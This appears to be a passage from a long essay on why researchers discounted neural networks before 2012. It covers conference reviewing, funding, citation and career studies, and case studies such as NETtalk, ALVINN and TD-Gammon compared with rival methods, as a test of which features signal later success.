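Reviewers can start a cascade or keep one going, since they decide which results other people see. The best-known sign of their attitude is a link between "neural networks" in a title and rejection, which the NIPS organizers reported in 2000. Simard and colleagues, who published this, gave no figures, and such word counts were sometimes done only for entertainment. *NIPS 2010* (2010), a blog post, lists "elephant", "snowboards" and "paranormal" among the words associated with acceptance, and "Carnegie" and "Mellon" among those associated with rejection. If someone checks a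 thousand words, about 50 will pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance. "Neural networks" was a more natural phrase to check than "elephant", so chance is a less likely explanation for the link in 2000.

Even if papers with "neural network" in the title really were rejected more often, the pattern could have reinforced itself. Once authors heard about it, those with a strong paper on networks had a reason to leave the phrase out of the title, so the papers that kept it may have been weaker on average.

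In *La revanche des neurones*, the French version of their history, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) describe an open conflict in which, between 1995 and 2007, institutions rarely supported work on neural networks and conferences rejected papers on them. After NIPS rejected papers from the groups around Hinton, LeCun and Bengio in 2007, those groups bused participants to a Vancouver hotel for their own session. In his talk there, LeCun asked who was afraid of non-convex functions. He had been telling colleagues that the field had an epidemic of "convexitis", and he argued that when experiments show something the theory cannot guarantee, the theory is inadequate.

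However, NIPS still accepted work from these researchers. It published a critique of local kernels by Bengio and colleagues in 2005 and their paper on pretraining in 2006.

In the clearest individual case, LeCun withdrew a paper from CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, early in 2012. He explained why in a letter to one of the organizers, and the letter soon circulated online. The paper described a convolutional network that labelled every part of a scene as road, sky, building and so on. LeCun wrote that the network beat all published results on three standard datasets and ran about ten times faster than its rivals, but that the reviewers had counted its lack of hand-designed features against it.

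The letter is a first-hand account from the time, but it gives only the author's side. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper a few months later, so other reviewers evidently thought it was sound. But CVPR accepted a different paper that year with "Deep Neural Networks" in its title. It came from Schmidhuber's laboratory, whose network had by then won three image contests, as Schmidhuber recalls in *2011* (2021). CVPR's reviewers were therefore willing to accept a paper on networks, though perhaps only because of the contest wins.

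Conferences also rejected good papers that had nothing to do with neural networks. David Lowe's SIFT, a method for describing distinctive points in an image, became one of the standard hand-designed features that networks later replaced. Lowe, quoted in Turing Post, recalls that the two main vision conferences both rejected early versions in about 1997 or 1998. One of them accepted SIFT in 1999, but only as a poster. By then Lowe had decided that vision researchers weren't interested and had applied for a patent.

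A single rejection is weak evidence about a paper's quality. In the blog post *An ICML reject*, researchers whose own paper had been rejected accept that mistakes are inevitable when a conference handles hundreds of submissions. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence had two NIPS committees judge the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them, and one rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. One or two famous rejections are therefore poor evidence of prejudice. A lower acceptance rate for neural network papers over many years would be much better evidence, but nobody seems to have published the numbers.

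### Advice and reputation

Opinions also spread by word of mouth. Cardon and colleagues interviewed three anonymous French researchers who had taken part in the revival of networks. One said that until 2010 nobody could get a paper on networks accepted, and that when LeCun came to the laboratory as a visiting professor, people had to make a sacrifice to have lunch with him because nobody wanted to go. The claim about papers is too strong, since NIPS had published work on networks, and the same interviewee put AlexNet's error rate at 17% when it was about 15%. But a young researcher would have noticed the kind of avoidance described in the lunch story, regardless of the evidence about networks.

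Another interviewee complained that SVM supporters answered every talk with the objection that networks were not convex. Hearing this from 50 people should not have counted for more than hearing it once, because it was a single argument whose strength a listener could judge directly.

Daphne Koller's reported remark that neural handwriting readers were too ad hoc to focus on shows how people can adopt a teacher's judgment without testing it. Koller was a leading expert on graphical models at Stanford, where Lukas Biewald studied. The only source for the remark is Biewald's recollection some 17 years later. In the passage Liu quotes, he wonders whether he should have tried harder to make networks work for his own applications. If his memory is right, Koller knew that networks were the best method for this task and had her own reason for preferring other work, while he relied on her judgment,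 unlike Norvig, who had at least built a network and seen it fail.

A method can also keep its reputation after the facts behind it have changed. Simard and colleagues thought research on networks had slowed because people believed training took "arcane black magic". They got their record on handwritten digits with a deliberately simple network, and suggested that some of the special tricks used with networks dated from a time of slower computers. Someone who heard in 1995 that networks were hard to train, and repeated it in 2003, was passing on an old observation.

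Still, the consensus was more than a cascade. In the example with the tests, one published test in favor of networks is enough to make the next researcher rely on their own result again. Networks had several published successes in 2003 alone, including the digit record and the win in the NIPS feature selection contest, but most researchers did not reconsider. They had reasons to think these results would not carry over to other tasks.

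Some of those reasons came from separate experience. Forecasters had tried networks on sales figures, speech researchers had compared them with conventional recognizers, and LeCun himself had got poor results on large images. Image processing specialist Roy Davies told Computer Vision News that the networks of the 1990s weren't reliable, that nobody knew how they worked, and that statistical methods could do the same job. These groups had limited contact with each other. According to Haigh's history in Communications of the ACM, even in 2011, when Michael Wooldridge invited machine learning specialists to help select papers for the main European AI conference, few were interested. So the consensus rested on several independent judgments, though far fewer than the number of people who shared it.

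### Money from Canada

At least one funder disagreed with the majority. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) supports small groups of researchers from different universities who want to work on a problem together. In 2004 it began a programme on neural computation and perception, led by Hinton, with LeCun and Bengio among its members. Cardon and colleagues call CIFAR the main supporter of this small, isolated group.

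CIFAR's programme probably helped neural network research most by bringing scattered researchers together, and some of the work would have continued anyway. The programme is often cited as proof that a little money kept the research going, and the timing fits, since Hinton's group introduced pretraining two years after it began. But Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had university posts, and their groups had already survived for years without the programme. Schmidhuber's laboratory won its contests outside it. The case does support the argument that a field can afford to fund a minority of researchers working on an unpopular method.

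Elsewhere, neural network research sometimes lacked money for reasons other than doubts about networks. Haigh notes that grants for all kinds of AI research became harder to get after the market for expert systems collapsed, and that attendance at AI conferences fell from 1986 until about 1999. Grant panels may also be more cautious than conferences. In a recent paper on research careers, Bao, Lu and Li review studies which found that panels tend to mark down novel proposals, whereas journal reviewers have favored novel manuscripts.

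Network researchers also had places to present their work. LeCun ran a yearly workshop on learning at Snowbird, Utah, from 1986 to 2012, according to KDnuggets' *The ICLR Experiment* (2016). In 2013 he and Bengio founded a conference, ICLR, with unusually open reviewing. By 2016 authors had to post each paper publicly the day they submitted it, so everyone could later see which ones the reviewers had rejected. A similar record for NIPS in 2000 would settle much of the argument about titles.

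### What citations and careers can reveal

Citation counts seem at first to contradict the view that researchers discounted neural networks. Cardon and colleagues collected 106,278 publications on neural networks and 65,522 on symbolic AI, which builds programs from logic and explicit rules. They then compared how many publications in each group were cited by other researchers over time. Symbolic AI led from the early 1960s, but neural networks were clearly ahead again from the mid-1990s, when machine learning researchers were turning to SVMs.

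The contradiction is only apparent, because the figures compare neural networks with symbolic AI, which was in decline. Neither set of search terms includes SVMs, and a separate map of the 100 authors most cited in papers on AI puts Vapnik in the same cluster as Hinton and LeCun. The method is too coarse to detect a dispute within machine learning. It does suggest that the low opinion of networks was limited to part of the research community, because the database covers all the sciences and many of those writing about networks were probably engineers and others who used them as a tool.

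*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026; first released in 2025) examines careers instead. It tracks 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NIPS between 2003 and 2012, using their papers at the two conferences until 2022. For each year, a language model compared the titles and abstracts of a researcher's new papers with those of their earlier ones and scored the similarity from 0 to 100. The average score was 41.

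Successful researchers changed direction more slowly, but mainly when success was measured by papers published rather than citations. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with a similarity score about three points higher, while moving up by half of the citation ranking was associated with an increase of less than one point.

After 2012, researchers who stayed closer to their earlier work published more papers but were cited less. A similarity score ten points higher was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year and a citation rank about 1.8 percentile points lower. The citation effect was modest, and it was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 before growing later. When Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of researchers with similar records before 2013, the more persistent ones published 0.84 more papers a year, but the gap in citations was only about one percentile point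 and could have been due to chance.

These results say very little about whether researchers had judged networks well before 2012:

- They describe how people responded after AlexNet, when the evidence was public and strong.
- The score measures change of any kind. Someone who had worked on networks since 1990 and carried on would count as persistent.
- Citations partly measure fashion. Bao and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the penalty to the popularity of topics, and acknowledge that they cannot separate reviewers' preferences from differences in quality.

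In the study, researchers who stayed with a familiar topic before 2013 also tended to publish more papers, with no measurable loss of citations. Someone who published on SVMs every year from 2003 to 2012 may have believed they were the best method, or may have kept working on them because that produced papers. Counting everyone who worked on SVMs as a vote against networks therefore exaggerates how many people had compared the two.

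### The case for the reviewers

Reviewers could say they were only asking for evidence, since many papers tested networks poorly, as Prechelt's audit had found. One of the French interviewees described LeCun telling colleagues that his ten-layer network did as well as their methods. They asked what was new about it, and he answered that there was not enough data. He was right about the data, but a reviewer who accepted every paper on the promise that its method would outperform others later would have accepted many bad ones.

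Most unfashionable methods also deserve to be obscure. Suppose reviewers consider 100 such methods, five of which will become important. They reject four of those five and 90 of the other 95. They have missed most of the important methods, and people will still talk about those four mistakes twenty years later, but 90 of the 94 rejections, or 96%, were correct.

This is a good defence of rejecting a paper because its evidence is weak. It doesn't justify rejecting a paper with strong results because a network learned the features, as LeCun said reviewers did in 2012. It also doesn't justify treating the published record as neutral. If reviewers see 100 equally good papers on each method and accept 30 on SVMs and 15 on networks, the proceedings will contain twice as many successes for SVMs. A reader who takes this as confirmation that SVMs are better is counting the reviewers' opinion twice.

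How much someone in 2000 should have relied on the consensus depends on what else they knew. A newcomer who had read nothing about either method had good reason to follow it, since several groups had found real problems with networks. A specialist had already read most of the theorems, comparisons and reports of failed training behind the consensus. If it counted as one more independent judgment for that specialist, it should have lowered a 12% estimate of networks' chances to about 6%.

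## Features that could have told a leading indicator from an isolated success

Someone in 2000 who did not want to rely on the consensus could have examined the successes themselves for signs that more would follow. An early result is a leading indicator if it correctly signals a method's later general success, and an isolated success if nothing comes of it outside its own task. The two can look identical on the day of a demonstration, but an outsider could have checked six features in published papers:

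1. Breadth: the same kind of system works on unrelated tasks, and people change little except its inputs and outputs.
2. Growth: results improve as the system and its training data get larger, without people adding new knowledge.
3. Catching up: the gap to the best rival method is shrinking or has already closed.
4. Replication: people outside the original laboratory get similar results.
5. Outside tests: the result survives commercial use, or a test that the developers do not control.
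6. A cheaper bottleneck: whatever holds the method back is getting cheaper for unrelated reasons.

A feature is useful only if it is more common among methods that later became widely used than among those that did not. Testing a feature therefore requires looking at methods that faded or found a narrower use, as well as at neural networks.

### NETtalk

NETtalk took seven letters of text at a time and output the speech sound for the middle one. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, trained the standard version, which had 80 hidden units and 18,629 weights, on words that people had transcribed into speech sounds. A commercial synthesizer, DECtalk, turned the output into audible speech, which sounded like babble at first but was understandable after ten passes through 1,024 words of a child's conversation. After 50 passes, 95% of the sounds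 were correct. On 439 new words from the same child, 78% were correct.

The paper also contained early evidence that adding hidden units and layers improved performance. On the 1,000 most common English words, a network without hidden units levelled off at 82%, while one with 120 hidden units reached 98%. The larger network then got 77% of the sounds right in a dictionary of 20,012 words, most of which it had never seen. A network with two hidden layers and about as many weights got 80%. Soon afterwards, in 1988, Ning Qian and Sejnowski applied almost the same design to a different problem, predicting the local structure of proteins.

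Percentages of correct sounds flatter a program, however. If each sound in a seven-letter word has an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole word comes out right only 48% of the time. In 1998 Damper, Marchand and colleagues, in *A Comparison of Letter-to-Sound Conversion Techniques for English Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, counted whole words. They trained three learning methods on half of a 16,280-word dictionary and tested them on the other half:

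| Method | New words pronounced correctly |
|---|---|
| Combining parts of known words | 64% |
| Nearest neighbour | 57% |
| Network modelled on NETtalk | 46% |
| Hand-written rules (tested on the whole dictionary) | 26% |

The network had about a quarter as many weights as the largest NETtalk, so a bigger one might have done better. The rules were somewhat disadvantaged by using a different set of sound symbols, but the learning methods still far outperformed them. *Comparative evaluation of letter-to-sound conversion techniques for English text-to-speech synthesis* (1998) pointed out that this contradicted the prevailing opinion in the literature.

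After about ten years, NETtalk looked like a correct sign that learning from examples would beat hand-written rules, but a poor sign that networks were the best way to do that learning. Networks began to take over speech synthesis only around 2016, when DeepMind's WaveNet generated sound waves directly.

### ALVINN

ALVINN's network had a single hidden layer. It took in a coarse camera image, 30 by 32 pixels in later versions, and output a steering direction. *ALVINN*, the first paper on the system, reported that the network, trained on simulated pictures of roads, could follow real ones "under certain field conditions". Pomerleau later trained the network on examples of a person driving, which took less than five minutes. It could then drive on paved and unpaved lanes, on multilane roads and around obstacles, at up to 20 miles per hour. A later chapter by Pomerleau reported a top speed of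 55 miles per hour.

ALVINN's inventor, Pomerleau, then abandoned it. According to The Robot Report, he had an idea while driving through a snowstorm in the Rocky Mountains and immediately started again from scratch. Between about January and May 1995 he built RALPH, which soon did as well as ALVINN on local roads. RALPH had no neural network and instead worked out the curve of the road from lane markings, tyre tracks and other features running parallel to it. That July, RALPH steered a car for about 2,800 of the 2,850 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while Pomerleau and a doctoral student, Todd Jochem, worked the pedals.

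An observer in 1995 could fairly have counted it against networks that Pomerleau, who knew ALVINN best, had matched years of work on it in a few months by other means. The team was still optimistic about self-driving cars in general, and Pomerleau later told Carnegie Mellon University that they had expected full autonomy in 10 to 20 years. ALVINN looked much more like a leading indicator in 2016, when NVIDIA trained a convolutional network to steer a car directly from camera images and named ALVINN as its inspiration.

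### TD-Gammon

TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing both sides of the board. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes how the program compared its estimate of the result after each move with its previous estimate, and treated the difference as an error:

w(t+1) − w(t) = α [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] Σₖ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k)

Here w is the list of weights, Y(t) is the estimate at step t, and α is the learning rate. ∇Y(k) is the direction in which changing the weights raises the estimate at step k, and the sum runs over every position so far. If the estimated chance of winning rises from 60% to 70% after a move, the program changes the weights so that it will rate the preceding positions more highly next time. The number λ, between 0 and 1, makes the correction smaller for positions further back. When the game ends, the actual result replaces the next estimate.

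A network with 40 hidden units, given only the raw positions of the pieces, played 200,000 games against itself and became about as good as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier backgammon program, which had learned from expert games. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features, and the new program surpassed all others. In late 1991 it lost to top human players by 13 points over 51 games. A later version lost by 7 points over 38 games in 1992, and the version after that lost by one point over 40 games. Experts also changed how they played several opening rolls because of the program's analysis.

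People soon argued about whether TD-Gammon's success came from its training method or from the nature of backgammon. For *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* (1997), Pollack and Blair trained a similar network without backpropagation or temporal differences. They added random noise to the weights and played the altered network against the original. If the altered network won at least three games out of four, later raised to seven out of eight, they moved the original weights 5% of the way toward the altered ones. After 100,000 rounds, their network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a strong public program, and their best networks won about 45%.

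Pollack and Blair concluded that the learning method had not been essential to TD-Gammon's success. They credited self-play and backgammon itself, in which a lucky roll can reverse the game until quite late. These reversals make a program that plays itself less likely to get stuck in one pattern of play and stop improving.

Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”*, replied by testing his 1992 networks against the same opponent:

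| Hidden units | Games won against Pubeval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 20 | 56% |
| 40 | 60% |

Pollack and Blair's network also had 20 hidden units. Tesauro estimated that the difference between 56% and their results was equivalent to 400 to 550 points in the rating system for human players, about the gap between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated their experiment, progress stopped at 41%, and the weights were so small that the hidden units added almost nothing to what a simple weighted sum could do. So the learning method did matter. The table also provides the kind of growth curve Branwen had asked for, with each doubling of the network adding roughly 160 to 175 rating points.

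But Pollack and Blair were right that backgammon was unusually favorable, and Tesauro had given similar reasons in 1995. Dice force the program into new positions, and even random play eventually finishes a game. Small changes on the board usually change the chance of winning only slightly, and a program that uses just a weighted sum of the raw inputs already plays better than a typical human beginner. Tesauro expected chess and Go to be harder, because the value of a piece there depends more on the pieces around it.

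The early attempts at those games supported his view. Thrun's *Learning To Play the Game of Chess* described NeuroChess, which used hand-designed features and a second network trained on 120,000 expert games. It won about 13% of 2,400 games against the free program GNU-Chess when both searched equally far ahead, and almost none when GNU-Chess searched further. Its overall win rate was still rising, from 8.5% after 1,000 games, but training already took up to two weeks on as many as 20 workstations.

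The results in Go were more promising than their reputation suggests. In *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go* (1994), Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski first copied Tesauro's approach on a small board. Their network needed 659,000 games to narrowly beat a weak program called Wally. They then slid small filters across the board, as the zip code reader did across an image, and trained the network to predict which player would end up owning each point. This design narrowly beat Wally after only 3,000 games of self-play. Another version, trained against other programs, beat a commercial program set to a low playing level. These results showed that the central idea of the digit readers could help with a very different task.

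Most researchers concluded that TD-Gammon was an exception. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey of methods that learn from rewards, noted that nobody had repeated its success in another game and left open whether anyone could. According to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), poor results in other games led to "a widespread belief" that the approach worked only in backgammon, and the field turned mainly to linear models with better guarantees. The belief lasted about two decades. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits the Atari results of 2013 and the Go results of 2016 with showing that reinforcement learning with neural networks can be stable and general.

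In 1997 it was reasonable to call backgammon a special case, since even the program's developer had explained what was special about it. But it was less reasonable to conclude that neural networks were the wrong tool for learning from rewards, because NeuroChess had not stopped improving and a better design had cut the training needed in Go by a factor of about 200.

### Cheque reading and speech

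After ten years, the digit readers were in heavy commercial use but had not led to similar success with ordinary photographs. Speech networks had done clearly worse than conventional recognizers in DARPA's 1998 evaluation. Both lines of work looked like leading indicators only after the speech results of 2011 and AlexNet in 2012.

Of the five early successes, only cheque reading still looked like a clear win after a decade, and even that had hardly spread. An observer who waited ten years to see what followed would have become more sceptical.

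### Four other methods with early successes

Expert systems did very well on several of the features. By 1980 they had diagnosed infections, assessed mineral deposits and configured computers. In a blind evaluation published in 1979, specialists rated the drug recommendations of one program, MYCIN, at least as highly as those of medical faculty. By 1988 the Digital Equipment Corporation had 40 expert systems in use, and DuPont was saving about $10 million a year from its own, according to a history quoted by Muehlhauser. But every new ability required people to write more rules, and experts' time was not getting cheaper. After the market collapsed, the technique survived under other names, and Haigh's history in Communications of the ACM traces it into "business logic" and network security.

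Genetic algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions, combine parts of the better ones, and repeat. They date from the 1970s, and by the end of the 1980s people had applied them to problems from engineering design to scheduling. Haigh calls them a hot area of AI in the 1990s. They needed computing power, which was getting cheaper. In 2003 John Koza, the best-known advocate of evolving whole programs, reported that results had become more impressive with each of five roughly tenfold increases in computer time. In 2006 NASA flew an antenna that an evolutionary program had designed. Yet genetic algorithms remained a specialized tool, partly because someone had to choose the building blocks and a way of scoring candidates for each new problem.

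SVMs spread even faster. By 2000 researchers had used them to classify digits, news stories, faces and genes, and free software let anyone try them. Systems that used SVMs won the first two ImageNet competitions. Someone who predicted in 1998 that SVMs would be the leading method of the next decade would have been right, at least in machine learning research.

Boosted trees had fewer enthusiasts but stayed in use longer. In 2001 Paul Viola and Michael Jones used boosting to detect faces in real time, and in 2006 boosted trees came first in Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil's comparison. Burges, who wrote the tutorial on SVMs, was on the team that won Yahoo's 2010 contest for ranking search results, mostly with boosted trees. Boosted trees remained the usual first choice for tabular data into the 2020s, but did not become a general method for images, sound or text.

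### Which features separated them

The table gives the approximate date when an outsider could have seen each feature. "Yes" in the last column means the feature was visible from the start.

| Success or method | Breadth | Growth | Catching up | Replication | Outside test | Cheaper bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and cheque reading (1989) | 1994 | 1993 | Among the best throughout | By 2003 | 1996 | Yes |
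| NETtalk (1987) | 1988 | 1987 | No | 1987 | Lost, 1998 | Yes |
| ALVINN (1989) | 1989, with NETtalk | Not measured | No, replaced in 1995 | No | No | Yes |
| TD-Gammon (1992) | 2013 | 1995 | Ahead of other programs, 1992 | 1992 | 1992 | Yes |
| Speech networks (about 1990) | 1990, with NETtalk | 1999 | 2011 | By 2000 | Lost, 1998 | Yes |
| Expert systems (1970s) | By 1980 | No | Few rivals | By 1988 | 1979 | No |
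| Genetic algorithms (1970s) | By 1989 | Reported in 2003 | No | By 1989 | 2006 | Yes |
| SVMs (early 1990s) | By 2000 | Partly | By 2000 | By 2000 | 2010 | Partly |
| Boosted trees (late 1990s) | By 2001 | Partly | By 2006 | By 2006 | 2010 | Partly |

Neural networks succeeded at a wide range of tasks early on, but breadth did not distinguish them from the four comparison methods, which all had it too. This weakens the argument that the range of networks' successes needed an explanation. Expert systems had an equally impressive range in 1980, which turned out to be because patient people can write rules for many subjects.

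Replication and outside tests also favored some successes that turned out to be isolated. They are good at exposing exaggerated claims, as the 1998 pronunciation test did for NETtalk, but confirming that a result is real doesn't show that it will spread. Commercial use is an especially poor guide, because a company pays for the task it needs done today.

For most of the period, neural networks were not catching up with rival methods, which wrongly suggested that their early successes were isolated. In 2000, SVMs were rising, Pomerleau had replaced his own network, and speech networks were well behind. When networks did catch up, around 2010 and 2011, it was a reliable sign, but it gave only a year or two of warning.

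The most useful feature was that results improved as the system grew, provided that the resource limiting its size was also getting cheaper. Improvement with size shows only what a larger system could do if somebody could afford it, while cheaper computers help every method that runs on them. Expert systems lacked this combination, but by 2000 speech recognition was a precedent for taking the combination seriously. Haigh recounts that in 1984 IBM had a statistical speech recognizer with a 5,000-word vocabulary, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, personal computers were transcribing continuous speech with the same basic approach.

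SVMs and boosted trees only partly qualify. Both improved with more data, but SVMs could not adapt their features to the data and were slow to train on large datasets. Designing better features took skilled labour, which had not become cheaper.

Genetic algorithms are hard to distinguish from neural networks here, because Koza's report describes results that also grew as the resource limiting them became cheaper. The best way to tell the two apart would have been to scale up both on the same task. The backgammon dispute came close to this by accident. Pollack and Blair's method, a simple relative of genetic algorithms, stalled at about 41% when Tesauro ran it, while temporal difference learning kept improving as the network grew. One game is very little evidence, but it was the right kind of comparison, and it was in print by 1998.

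Neural networks also had growth curves on more tasks than people seem to have noticed. By 1999, four separate literatures had published them for pronunciation, digits, backgammon and speech. Suppose each trend had a 70% probability if networks were going to become dominant and 40% if they were not, the same invented numbers used for the Berkeley speech results. If the four trends were independent, they would raise a 12% estimate to 56%. But they are not independent, because anyone who has seen one network improve with size will expect the next to do so as well. If each trend after the first had an 80% probability if networks were going to become dominant and 70% if they were not, the estimate would rise only to 26%.

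The lower figure is easier to defend. The pronunciation and backgammon networks were tiny, and the effect of going from 10 hidden units to 40 is weak evidence about the effect of going to a million. Most of these results also didn't include a rival method enlarged over the same range. Still, a careful reader who had collected all four results could have concluded that networks deserved a much larger trial than they were getting.

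### How far to trust the pattern

Five methods are too few to establish a rule. If a coin toss decided whether each method had each of the six features, there would still be about a one in six chance that at least one feature picked out neural networks alone. Growth picks them out alone only if the backgammon comparison is included.

The choice of cases is also biased. NETtalk, ALVINN and TD-Gammon are famous partly because neural networks won, and if networks had lost, a historian might have picked different examples. The features also come from people who know the outcome, since "improves with scale" is now a common description of neural networks. Adding methods that lost reduces this bias but does not remove it, because the scores involve judgment. Someone who counted Koza's report as strong evidence of growth, or who thought SVMs fully qualified, would find no feature that separated the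 groups.

In 2013 Béla Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested forecasting formulas on the past costs of 62 technologies and found that simple extrapolations from time or cumulative production worked fairly well. So if a bottleneck has been getting cheaper for decades, it is reasonable to bet that it will continue to. But their data covered technologies that people had kept making, and a falling cost is not enough to predict which of the methods that depend on it will succeed.

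People are not obviously better now at predicting which AI methods will succeed. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues asked specialists in language processing which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. The specialists were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance, while a language model trained on earlier results was right 64.4% of the time. But the ideas were similar and were tested soon after they were proposed. Sceptics in 2000 faced a task much closer to forecasting in 2025 which method will dominate in 2040, and nobody can score such a forecast yet.
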